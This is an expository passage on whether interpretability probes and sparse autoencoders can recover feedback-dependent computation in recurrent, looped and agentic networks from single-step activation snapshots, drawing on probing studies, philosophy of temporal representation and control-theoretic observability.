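# Interpreting recurrent and agentic neural networks from activation snapshots at single time steps

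## What is an activation snapshot, and where does feedback occur in AI systems?

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. Interpretability research tries to explain what a network does by examining these activations. Many of its methods use only a snapshot, the activations at a single moment, to infer what the network represents or is about to do. But many AI systems feed their own results back into themselves. A recurrent network carries a state from one step to the next, a language model takes the words it has just written as input, and an agent changes its surroundings, which changes what it observes next. The question is whether snapshots can recover a computation that depends on such feedback over time.

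For example, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to predict whether a language-model agent needs a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine. The agent decides at each step whether to call a tool or answer by itself. The researchers first had six models attempt every task without tools, and marked the tasks each model failed as needing one. They then recorded each model's activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the task description, before the model had written anything. A simple classifier trained on 900 tasks predicted from these activations which of 2,250 new tasks needed a tool, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random task that needs a tool above a random task that does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the models called tools far more often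 than they needed to. Under neutral instructions, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks.

The reading was therefore accurate, but the model's behaviour didn't match it. Between the reading and the tool call, the model writes tokens and reads them back, and after the call it receives a result that shapes its next decision. Interpretability has few tools for studying this process. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that most current methods for tracing a network's internal pathways explain the choice of one specific token, and that behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse. The practical demand for activation readings is also growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems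 without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less information for a monitor that reads only the text.

### Activations, snapshots and probes

Training fixes a network's weights. The activations come anew with each input, and as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) put it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they are rich in information but, as raw numbers, opaque to a human reader. A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, computes one list of activations for each token at each layer. Write r(ℓ, t) for the list at layer ℓ and token position t. Each layer adds its results to the list it receives:

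r(ℓ, t) = r(ℓ−1, t) + attention output + MLP output

In each transformer layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a small network called the MLP processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running total at each position, which researchers call the residual stream.

A snapshot is a record of some or all of a network's activations at one time step. In the tool-call experiment, it was r(ℓ, t) for all layers ℓ at a single t. Choosing what to record requires care. For example, in Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, each block returns two lists whose sum is the residual stream. Saving only the accumulated list gives a snapshot from one block too early. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) measured the resulting relative error as 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end.

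A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property from activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a learned weight and add up the products. Sparse autoencoders are another tool for reading snapshots. They rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few learned directions, each meant to represent one concept. An intervention is a deliberate change to activations or weights, made to see what effects it has.

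### A state that carries over

A recurrent network has a hidden state, the activations it carries from one step to the next. (Papers on transformers often use the same term for any r(ℓ, t), whether or not it carries over.) An update rule f turns the current state and the current input into the next state:

h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t))

A simple example is a running sum. The rule is f(h, x) = h + x, the state starts at 0, and the inputs are 3, −1 and 4.

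- Step 1: h(1) = 0 + 3 = 3
- Step 2: h(2) = 3 − 1 = 2
- Step 3: h(3) = 2 + 4 = 6

The input 3 arrives once but affects every later state. This is feedback, a causal path by which what a system computes now affects what it computes later. We can reveal the path by intervening on the state. If we set h(1) to 10 and leave the inputs unchanged, the next two states become 9 and 13. A snapshot at step 2 contains the number 2. A probe could read the correct sum from it every time, but the reading would not include the rule "add the new input".

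A trajectory is the sequence of states a system passes through, like the path of a thrown ball. A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged, such as a marble at rest at the bottom of a bowl or a pencil balanced on its tip. An attractor is a state or set of states to which nearby trajectories converge. The marble's resting state is an attractor, but the pencil's is not, because a slight push makes the pencil fall. A limit cycle is an isolated closed trajectory. If it is attracting, the system returns to it after a small disturbance, as the mechanism of a pendulum clock restores its regular swing after a light knock.

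With zero input, every state of the running sum is a fixed point and none attracts its neighbours, so the state preserves the total of past inputs. Under the rule f(h, x) = 0.5h + x, the state instead shrinks towards 0 from any starting value with zero input, and settles at 2 under a constant input of 1.

### Four clocks

The t in the update rule can count four different things, so a claim about "one time step" means little unless we know which one t counts.

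The shortest time step is one layer. Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the update rule changes at every step, and within one forward pass, no higher layer feeds back into a lower one. Probes at layers 10 and 20 read an earlier and a later step of the same feedforward computation.

Looped language models apply the same block of layers several times before they output a token, so time in them can also be counted in passes. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) count two layers that run eight times as 16 "virtual layers", though the block has weights for only two. The block is a recurrent network because its update rule is the same on every pass. Blayney and colleagues compared the residual stream of four looped models after each pass with its position after 128 passes. Three models quickly approached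 a fixed point, and the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. When the whole block is at a fixed point, each layer inside it has its own fixed point, and these can be far apart. The state can therefore be the same after every pass while still changing from layer to layer, in a cycle that repeats with each pass.

On the third clock, one tick is one token. The model writes a token, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. *SPORK* (2026) gives a measure of how much can change between two readings on this clock. It describes an experiment that interrupted Qwen3-32B just after its first generated token and forced it to write a tool call immediately. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants, the name of the tool matched the model's later free choice in 98.3% of cases. The exact arguments, such as the wording of a search query, matched in 7.6% of cases, rising to 61.0% after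 80% of the written reasoning and 97.5% at the end. The experiment did not read activations, so a probe might find more at the start than the forced call revealed. Still, a reading that identifies the tool early may come long before the model could produce the arguments it will eventually use.

The slowest clock counts the agent's actions. One tick covers an observation, whatever the model writes in response, an action, and the reply from the surroundings, and it may contain thousands of tokens. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, write this agent loop as a chain of updates. In slightly simplified notation:

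- Perception: x(t) = enc(o(t)), which turns the observation o(t) into tokens
- Memory: h(t) = u(h(t−1), x(t))
- Decision: a(t) = π(h(t), x(t)), where π is the agent's policy
- Environment: E(t+1) = g(E(t), a(t)), which yields the next observation o(t+1)

The memory line has the same form as the recurrent update. The environment line makes the next input depend on the system's last action. The running sum has no such line because its inputs, 3, −1 and 4, were fixed in advance.

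Training adds another timescale, measured in weight updates. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, warns against confusing it with the timescale measured in passes through the network, because the point at which information becomes available during a run differs from the point at which training produced it.

### Where each system keeps its state

| System | Where the state sits between steps | What a typical snapshot records |
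|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, such as some agents that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban | The hidden state, a list of fixed length | All or part of the hidden state |
| Looped language model | Between passes, the residual stream at every token position; between tokens, the same stores as an ordinary language model | The residual stream at one position after one pass |
| Ordinary language model | The text so far, with the attention keys and values that the model computes from it | The residual stream at one token position |
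| Tool-using agent | The text in its context window, keys and values, files, external databases, and the environment | The residual stream at one token position, often just before an action |

A snapshot of a simple recurrent network can be complete if it records the whole hidden state, because that is all the network itself carries forward. Mamba keeps its recurrent state inside each block, separate from the residual stream that researchers usually probe, so a snapshot of that stream alone can be incomplete. Some looped models also receive their original input again at every pass (input injection), so their next state depends on both that input and the current state.

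Most of the state a language model carries from one token to the next lies outside the latest position. At every layer, attention computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, and adds more of a token's value to the current position when its key is a better match. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. A snapshot of the residual stream at the newest token omits this cache, except for the information attention has already copied from it.

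The architecture also limits where feedback can go. At the next token, layer 20 can read what layer 19 produced at the current token, through the stored keys and values, but layer 5 cannot. In an ordinary transformer, a late layer's result can reach the early layers only if the model writes it out as a token and reads it back in. A looped model can also return the result on its next pass, because the output of the block's top layer is fed into its bottom layer.

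An agent's state is spread even more widely, because some of it can be stored in files. Suppose the agent saves a note to a file, the text that mentions the note drops out of the context window, and the agent opens the file forty actions later. Once that text is gone, the note exists only on disk until the agent opens the file, so a complete recording of the network at any step in between would miss it.

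### Decodable information and used information

Even when the snapshot contains the relevant information, a successful probe may have learned the task on its own, and the network may not use the information the probe decodes.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised the classic check for whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the network encodes or what the probe itself has learned. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe on those labels. A probe can predict random labels only by memorising them. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%, so its accuracy on the real task is better evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech.

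In a sequence, a probe can also use a state's position in time as a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to this problem. Its probes predict which activations from a chain of written reasoning succeed when the researchers copy them into another run, a method called patching. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 with LLaMA 3.1 8B. Baselines can also make a result look smaller. In a small looped model, Lam-Muir could identify the coming answer from activations in 5.6% of cases, compared with 2.5% for an untrained copy, but a baseline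 built on the frequency of the answers reached 4.8%.

Researchers have to intervene on a network to find out whether it uses the information a probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on the language model BERT, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label, then tested whether BERT could still predict words. Probes could tell where a phrase starts with 85% accuracy, yet deleting that information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94% to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction.

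Elazar and colleagues qualify their result on phrase boundaries, suggesting that BERT may use these boundaries only in layers before the one they tested. In a recurrent system, information that doesn't affect the output at one step may affect it ten steps later, and a test that measures only the immediate output would count that information as unused.

Many studies delete only the single direction that one probe found. Jiang tested this on small networks trained to track a running state, such as parity, which is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In a Mamba network, a new probe read the parity with 98.8% accuracy after the deletion, compared with 98.7% before, because the information was stored redundantly. If a network stores the same value twice, as (y, y), deleting the first copy leaves the second intact. But repeated deletion reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models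 by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by less than 3%. Repeated deletion removes only what linear probes can find, so information in a nonlinear code could remain.

The same caution applies to agents that call too many tools. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, found that on arithmetic problems the need for a tool and the decision to call one disagreed in 26.5% to 54.0% of cases, depending on the model. Probes could often decode both the need and the coming call, but in late layers the two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models mostly fail at turning recognition into action. They may be right, but Jiang's result weakens the geometric part of their argument, because each direction is only one of several from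 which a probe could decode the same information. When Sun and colleagues' probe classified a tool as unnecessary, they began the model's reply with a sentence saying so, and tool calls fell by 38% with a 1.7% loss in accuracy. Because the model receives the probe's output as text, this leaves open whether the model's own decision ever draws on the activations that the probe reads.

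## Why suppose that content is carried by single moments?

When a probe predicts from the activations at one token that a task needs a tool, it is natural to say that those activations represent that need. Philosophers distinguish the content of a representation, which is what it is about, from its vehicle, which is the physical thing that carries the content. On a map, a blue line is the vehicle and the river is the content. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) likewise treats mental representations as physical things with meaning.

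A vehicle and its content can have very different properties. A speaker needs two seconds to say "the storm lasted a week". Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, warns against projecting the properties of one onto the other, and the warning applies to time. In the running sum, the state at step 2 is a single number that stands for the total of two inputs from different steps. It is therefore not puzzling that a momentary state can have content about the past or the future. It remains open whether every vehicle is complete at a single step, or whether some content is carried only by a stretch of activity.

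Philosophers have worked out these options most fully for human experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) distinguishes three models. On the cinematic model, experience is a rapid series of still frames, each of which is momentary and represents only a single moment. On the retentional model, each episode of experience is also momentary, but its content includes the recent past, which is how a listener can hear one note as following another. On the extensional model, the episode itself lasts a short while. Researchers who use a probe to read a running total or a plan off one snapshot assume, as the retentional model does, that a momentary state can have content that extends beyond that moment.

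### Hurley's case against temporal atomism

The philosopher Susan Hurley named temporal atomism in *Consciousness in Action* (1998) and argued against it. On this view, there is a determinate conscious experience at each instant, "carried by subpersonal processes moment by moment, snapshot by snapshot" (quoted in Madary, *Showtime at the Cartesian Theater?*). Subpersonal processes are the mechanisms inside a person, as opposed to the person who has the experience.

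Hurley's argument builds on Daniel Dennett's *Consciousness Explained* (1991). Dennett attacked the idea of a "Cartesian Theater", a place in the brain where the order in which signals arrive determines the order in which a person experiences things. Hurley held that belief in the theater encourages temporal atomism. This is plausible, because if such a place existed, there would be a fact at every instant about what had arrived there. Part of Dennett's evidence was masking, in which a second stimulus, shown just after a first, stops people from reporting the first. This suggests that the first stimulus had not determined the experience when it arrived. An atomist can answer that people did experience the first stimulus, but the second erased their memory of it.

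In Hurley's alternative, vehicles are essentially dynamic, and a static arrangement of neurons may be the wrong kind of thing to carry an experience. Madary similarly holds that the trajectory through the space of brain states matters, rather than the location at any one instant.

Hurley then argued that vehicles extended in time will often be extended in space too, because tracing the causes forward reveals loops through the brain, the body and the surroundings. Madary limits this claim in two ways. First, the inference holds only where the causal structure supports it, since a neuron that fires repeatedly takes up time without taking up more space. Second, a cause that travels outward without returning does not count. When someone fires a pistol, the bullet's flight is not part of the intention to fire, because the flight has no effect back on that intention. By this test, a log file that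 an agent writes and never opens is not part of any candidate vehicle, but a note that it opens forty actions later could be.

Hurley's book is about conscious experience, so applying her point to AI systems extends it. Asking her question about vehicles doesn't require assuming that the systems have experiences. But not all of her evidence applies to them, since masking is a fact about what people report seeing.

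Whether single moments carry content is unsettled even for human experience. *Experience and time* traces several puzzles to the mistake of analysing experience into independent short slices, and *Material constitution, the neuroscience of consciousness, and the temporality of experience* (2015) argues that brain states and conscious states must both be events with duration. By contrast, Torrengo defends an "atomist dynamic model" of temporal experience. Prosser (2017), in *Rethinking the Specious Present*, rejects current versions of the idea that experience takes in a short interval at once, and explains the experience of motion with a "dynamic snapshot theory". As the name suggests, an instant can include more than a still picture shows; a thrown ball, for example, has a velocity at every instant, which a record of that instant could include.

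### The case for the present moment

Ned Block made the most direct case against Hurley's side in a 2005 review of *Action in Perception*, a book by her collaborator Alva Noë. Block asked for the minimal supervenience base of an experience, meaning the smallest set of physical facts that determines the experience. His answer, which he presents as the orthodox view, is that the base of an experience at time t is a physical property that the brain has at t. On this view, feedback from the body and the world affects which state the brain is in, but given that state, the history makes no further difference to the experience.

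Madary replies that this restates temporal atomism, the view in dispute. He adds, in fairness to Block, that Noë's book doesn't explicitly reject atomism. The reply shows that Block's argument won't persuade anyone who already sides with Hurley, but it gives no independent reason to side with her. Madary draws his independent reasons from masking and the brain's constant background activity.

Madary also uses this background activity to answer Jesse Prinz. Prinz (2006) proposed testing whether experience changes when the environment changes but the brain is held fixed. Madary calls a fixed brain a philosopher's fiction, because living brains change spontaneously even when their input is constant. This answer transfers poorly to AI. Researchers can save the complete state of a neural network, restore it, and run it again in different surroundings. Given the same next input and the same random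 choices, the network will compute the same next output. In this mathematical sense, a full state fixes the future. Block's picture of the present moment therefore has a strong counterpart in neural networks if the snapshot is complete, but most snapshots of language models are not.

Prinz also appealed to the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who stimulated patients' brains with electrodes and heard them report vivid experiences. One could say that the electrode switched on a brain state sufficient for, for example, the smell of burnt toast. Madary prefers to say that it disturbed a process that was already running, since the patients were conscious before and after, and that the rest of the process may have contributed to the smell. Interventions on neural networks can be described in the same two ways. If changing one activation at one token alters the answer, the activation made a difference,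 but the rest of the network and the earlier text were also involved. Researchers can go further than Penfield could, because they can patch the activation into runs with different surrounding states and see whether it has the same effect.

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that Hurley's side confuses what causes a process with what constitutes it. In an air-conditioning system, a thermostat, a fan and a compressor all help, but only the evaporator coil cools the air. Similarly, eye movements and feedback from the muscles may help bring about perception while the perceiving happens in the skull. Madary answers that cooling has a definite place and time, whereas an experience that depends on an extended process may have neither. He also argues that Adams and Aizawa's only criterion for a constituent is that it lies inside a boundary they chose beforehand.

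His own example, taken from the mathematician Steven Strogatz, is a pair of runners on a circular track who want to run together. In slightly changed notation, with p for each runner's position and v for each one's preferred pace:

- Harold: dp₁/dt = v₁ + K₁ sin(p₂ − p₁)
- Eric: dp₂/dt = v₂ + K₂ sin(p₁ − p₂)

The constants K measure how strongly each runner adjusts to the other. If Harold prefers 10 laps an hour, Eric prefers 8, and both K's are 2 in the same units, they settle at 9 laps an hour, with Harold a twelfth of a lap ahead. Madary concludes that Eric's pace can't be explained in terms of Eric alone, which follows from the equations. He also says that we cannot assign precise causal roles to the parts of such systems, but his example doesn't support that. The shared pace is (K₂v₁ + K₁v₂)/(K₁ + K₂), so if Harold's preferred pace drops by 1 lap an hour, the shared pace drops by exactly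 0.5. We can therefore measure Harold's contribution by changing his preferred pace, even though we would miss it if we looked only at Eric.

Madary ends with the modest externalist claim that our best dynamical models of perception will include things outside the skull. Hurley had likewise drawn the boundary according to explanatory success. We can ask the same question about AI agents without a theory of constitution, because researchers can compare a model of an agent's behaviour that includes its files and surroundings with one that leaves them out.

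Rick Grush objected that some dynamical accounts of time consciousness themselves confuse vehicle with content. One of his targets was van Gelder's *Wooden Iron?*, a paper about our awareness of things such as tunes as lasting through time. The mistake to avoid is inferring that a brain process represents time because it unfolds in time, with each state shaped by earlier ones. Every physical process has a past that shaped it. The width of a tree's rings depends on the rainfall of earlier years, but that doesn't mean the tree represents the rainfall to itself. Likewise, feedback in a recurrent network guarantees that the hidden state depends on earlier inputs, but not that the state is about any of them.

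### The governor of a steam engine

The philosopher Tim van Gelder gave the dynamical view its best-known example in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). James Watt's centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outward and rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. With θ for the angle of the arms from the vertical and ω for engine speed, the equation for the arms is:

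d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

The left side is the acceleration of the arm angle. On the right, the first term is the outward effect of the rotation, where n is the gearing between engine and spindle. The second is the pull of gravity g on arms of length l, and the third is friction at the hinges. Another equation, which van Gelder only outlines, makes the change in engine speed ω depend on the valve, which the arms set. Arm angle and engine speed therefore affect each other continuously.

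Van Gelder argued that nothing in the governor represents anything. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), answered that the arm angle represents engine speed. On his account, representation involves something represented, something that represents it, and a user that acts on the representation. In the governor, these are the speed of the flywheel, the angle of the arms, and the valve.

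Van Gelder first argued that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that the word doesn't matter. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put the speed into a form the valve mechanism could use, and anyone explaining the device to a newcomer would begin with that fact. Van Gelder next argued that a correlation between the arms' angle and the speed would not be enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, which is why he also requires that a representation have a user.

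Van Gelder then denied that there is a proper correlation, because the arms lag behind the engine except at equilibrium. The equation shows how large the error can be. When the arms are at rest at an angle above zero, both derivatives are zero and cos θ = (g/l)/(nω)². If g/l is 20 and (nω)² is 25, both in units of one per second squared, cos θ is 0.8 and the arms rest at about 37°. If (nω)² then jumps to 40, the new resting angle is 60°, but for a moment the arms are still at 37°. Converting that angle to speed with the resting formula gives a speed about 21% too low.

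Bechtel replies that a representation can lag behind what it represents and can be wrong. He borrows Ruth Millikan's example of a radiation detector that has only ever given false alarms. Its alarms still represent radiation leaks, because signalling leaks is their function.

The arms' motion contains the missing information. At the moment of the jump they accelerate at 40 × 0.8 × 0.6 − 20 × 0.6 = 7.2 radians per second squared. An observer who measures angle, velocity and acceleration can solve the equation for ω and recover the new speed exactly. The movement therefore carries the speed more faithfully than the position does, which seems to support Hurley. But the linkage responds only to position. If content depends on a user, as Bechtel holds, the extra information in the movement isn't part of what the arms represent for the valve, even though an observer can use it.

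Van Gelder considered his last argument the deepest: angle and speed determine each other at all times, and this relationship is too subtle to describe as one thing standing in for another. Bechtel replies that something can stand in for a quantity while it is coupled to that quantity and helps to change it. He seems right, and his position matters for AI because otherwise feedback alone would rule out representation in every recurrent network and every agent. He also quotes van Gelder and Robert Port as allowing that trajectories and attractors can have representational status, and he welcomes these as new formats for representations.

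### Content, decoding and explanation

Debates over snapshots easily run three claims together:

- A momentary state has content.
- Researchers can decode that content from the state.
- Decoding it explains the behaviour.

The arguments of Hurley, Dennett and Block concern whether a momentary state can have content, and have little bearing on whether a probe can decode content from that state. Even if Hurley were right and a content belonged only to an extended process, a snapshot could still reveal it, as a photograph of a golfer in mid-swing lets a viewer guess the stroke although no single frame contains a swing. Her view therefore gives no reason to expect probes to fail, so an accurate probe is no evidence against it.

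A signal can also have content that can't be decoded from it. On Millikan's account, her alarms represent leaks, but nobody could train a probe on them to detect leaks, because they have never coincided with one. Conversely, Elazar and colleagues could decode phrase boundaries from BERT that it seemed not to use for predicting words. On Bechtel's account, that information would count as content only if it had some other user. Bechtel treats correlation mainly as a way to find candidate representations. He cites a 1959 study of the frog's retina, in which Jerome Lettvin and colleagues found cells that fire when a small dark shape moves across the visual field. The firing alone fits "small moving blob" as well as "bug". The researchers called the cells bug detectors because the frog responds to their firing in ways that would catch bugs.

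Explaining what a system does requires more than knowing what its states represent or being able to decode them. If someone reverses a governor's linkage so that rising arms open the valve, the altered engine can still have the same speed and arm angle as an ordinary one at a given moment. The angle represents the speed in both engines, and a decoder reads it equally well in both. Yet after a disturbance the ordinary engine returns to its normal speed, while the altered one runs faster and faster. The engines differ in how the angle affects the valve, which no reading of the angle includes.

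Van Gelder's arguments from explanatory usefulness and from mutual influence show that naming the arm angle's content leaves the engine's steadiness unexplained, but not that the angle lacks content. Bechtel calls his own explanation mechanistic because it identifies three components and how each acts on the next. He notes that such explanations can include feedback loops, as in fermentation, where some reactions consume what others produce. He thinks some dynamical models explain behaviour in a different way, by deriving it from a general law and a starting condition, and that the two kinds of explanation complement each other.

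### Vehicles in neural networks

Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" for both vehicle and content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post for these researchers, gives examples. A 2020 paper by Chris Olah and colleagues describes features as parts of a network, such as curve detectors in its early layers. A 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues mostly uses the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but sometimes for directions in the space of activations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that distinguishing vehicle from content replaces this confusion with two research questions: which contents a model represents, and which parts or aspects of its activity carry them.

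The usual answers to the second question pick out something present at a single moment. Early work on image models looked for single neurons that stood for single properties. As models grew, many researchers came to think that a network spreads its features over many neurons, as nearly perpendicular directions in activation space. A neuron's activation and a position along a direction can both be read from the list of activations at one time step. The post includes the way activity unfolds over time as a possible vehicle in brains, but its examples for artificial networks are units, regions and directions. These examples are not an argument against dynamic vehicles. Shea uses "state" loosely to include events and processes, and his account of representation does not limit vehicles to instants.

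Momentary vehicles are a reasonable place to start because they are convenient. A probe or sparse autoencoder takes a fixed-length list of numbers as input, and a recording at one position supplies one. But even a vehicle that exists at a single step does not have its content by itself. Shea holds that content must depend on how inputs produce a representation, how it interacts with other representations, and what behaviour results. The same list of numbers could therefore have different content in another network, or none.

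Hurley's paper on vehicles suggests a way to decide what belongs to a vehicle. She separates the processes that explain a particular thought on a particular occasion from those that explain why a thinker can have thoughts of that type at all, such as upbringing and evolution. Only the first kind can be part of the vehicle. In a language model, training would correspond to upbringing, while activity during a run could be part of the vehicle. Hurley then asks why relations between distributed events inside a nervous system should qualify as vehicles when relations that cross into the environment should not. She leaves the question open, but she considers a neural network whose own words bring replies that become its next input, which is similar to a language model in conversation.

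Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division into parts. Sparse autoencoders find more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's settings, and researchers usually treat this as a defect in the method. Williams and colleagues suggest that different divisions may suit different purposes, such as controlling a model's outputs, understanding how it generalises, or detecting deception. Their examples concern divisions of activation space, but the argument applies equally to divisions of time. Stopping a dangerous command may require only the snapshot just before it, while an engineer who wants to know why the agent reached that command after forty steps may also need the earlier steps.

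## What does a snapshot determine, and what does it leave open?

How much earlier steps can add to a snapshot depends on how much of the network's state it records. A complete state determines the future, given the update rule, later inputs and any random choices. Earlier steps then add nothing to the prediction, because they affect later steps only through that state. If two runs of the same network have the same recorded state, later inputs and random choices but still diverge, the snapshot is missing part of the state.

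The state alone determines much less. In the running sum, the state 2 could come from the inputs 3 and −1, 1 and 1, or 50 and −48, so we can't recover the history from it. The state doesn't determine the update rule either. If the next input is 4, the rule h + x gives 6 and the rule 0.5h + x gives 5.

Researchers who study AI models have the weights, so in one sense they already know the rule. But billions of weights explain very little by themselves, and probes and sparse autoencoders learn only from recorded activations.

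### Two networks with identical snapshots

Suppose a network's hidden state is a point (cos θ, sin θ) that moves around a circle of radius 1. One such network adds 30° to θ at every step, and another subtracts 30°. If both start at 0° and we record twelve steps, the first visits 0°, 30°, 60° and so on up to 330°, while the second visits the same twelve points in the order 0°, 330°, 300° and so on down to 30°, each point once.

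The two sets of snapshots are therefore identical if their order is ignored. The same probe decodes the angle perfectly in both networks, and a sparse autoencoder would learn from the same data whichever set it was trained on. No method that treats snapshots as an unordered collection can tell the networks apart, although they turn in opposite directions.

Keeping the snapshots in order solves this problem. If 60° is followed by 90°, the network adds 30°. With more candidate rules, we need more steps. If we assume only that the rule is linear, so that h(t+1) = M h(t) for some unknown 2 × 2 matrix M, then M has four unknown entries. Each pair of consecutive snapshots gives two equations, so three snapshots in a row are enough to find M.

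If the rule may be nonlinear, even an endless recording can fail to determine it. A third network could add 30° and also move the point halfway back to radius 1 whenever it is off the circle. On the circle, it behaves exactly like the first network. If we push both points out to radius 1.2, the first network's point stays at 1.2, while the third's moves to 1.1, then 1.05. The circle is an attractor for the third network only. An undisturbed recording can't reveal this difference, because the point never leaves the circle, but a single intervention can.

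This is less of a concern for anyone who monitors one particular model, because complete snapshots of a single trained network always differ between two runs that would behave differently given the same inputs. Suppose a network can turn either way, depending on an instruction it received at the start. Its weights are the same in both runs, so the difference must lie in its state or its inputs. If nobody repeats the instruction, the network has to store it, perhaps as a third coordinate equal to +1 or −1, and a complete snapshot will include that coordinate. The snapshots still don't include the rule that takes the network from one state to the next.

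### Recovering the rest of the state from later readings

Most snapshots are incomplete. Suppose we record only the first coordinate, cos θ, and read 0.5. The angle could be +60° or −60°. If we know that the network adds 30° per step, we can tell which it was from the next reading, which is 0 if the point moved from +60° to 90° and 0.87 if it moved from −60° to −30°. A later reading contains information about the second coordinate because that coordinate affects the first coordinate one step later.

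Control theory, the mathematics of measuring and steering systems, has a general test for when this works. Take a linear network whose state has n coordinates, and write y for what we record:

- Update: h(t+1) = M h(t)
- Recording: y(t) = C h(t)

Starting from h, the successive readings are Ch, CMh, CM²h and so on. Stack C, CM and the rest, up to CMⁿ⁻¹, into one matrix. If the rank of this matrix (its number of independent rows) is n, then n readings identify the starting state, and engineers call the system observable. If the rank is lower, some different states produce the same readings forever. In the rotation example, n is 2:

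- C = (1, 0)
- CM = (0.87, −0.5)

Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. The missing coordinate is (0.87 y(0) − y(1)) / 0.5, which is 0.87 when y(0) = 0.5 and y(1) = 0. If the network instead makes a half turn at every step, CM becomes (−1, 0), a multiple of C, and the rank falls to 1. The readings then alternate between 0.5 and −0.5, and the second coordinate never affects them.

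The test's answer is yes or no, but noise makes observability a matter of degree. For a network whose state turns by 1° per step, the formula divides by sin 1°, about 0.017, so an error of 0.01 in the second reading shifts the estimate by 0.57, more than half the circle's radius.

We needed to know the rule because the readings 0.5 and 0 fit both a network that adds 30° starting from +60° and one that subtracts 30° starting from −60°. Their readings also match at every later step, because an angle and its negative have the same cosine. We can therefore identify the state from readings of the first coordinate only if we already know the direction of rotation. We can determine the direction by intervening on the unrecorded coordinate. If we set it to 1 when the first coordinate is 0.5, the next reading is −0.07 in the network that adds 30° and 0.93 in the one that subtracts 30°.

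In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved a theorem for nonlinear systems that applies even when the observer doesn't know the rule. Suppose the states of a system form a smooth, bounded surface of dimension d, and we record one number at each step. In typical cases, a list of 2d + 1 successive readings corresponds to exactly one state. These lists trace a smoothly distorted copy of the system's trajectory, which researchers call a delay embedding. A circle has dimension 1, so the theorem guarantees that three readings are enough in typical cases, although two were enough for the rotation.

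The theorem assumes that the update rule is smooth and reversible, so that every state has exactly one predecessor, and that the recorded number depends smoothly on the state. It also assumes no noise and no outside input. "Typical" excludes special cases such as the half turn. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (Zang, Hao and Cai, 2026) points out that whether a history of observations identifies the state depends on the dynamics, on what the observer measures and on the external input. Jaroslav Stark extended the theorem in 1999 to systems driven by outside input.

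AI systems often don't meet the theorem's original conditions. A network that overwrites its memory is not reversible, since many earlier states lead to the same later one. Language models usually sample their tokens at random, and agents keep receiving new input. The theorem is therefore a reason to try reading several steps together, since they can contain information that no single step does, but it doesn't guarantee that this will work. A delay embedding also doesn't identify the parts of a system or how they affect each other. For example, readings of the first coordinate give the same embedding for both rotating networks.

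### Stored information that a probe can miss

When a probe fails to find some information in a snapshot, the network may still store it somewhere the researcher did not record, or in a form the probe cannot decode.

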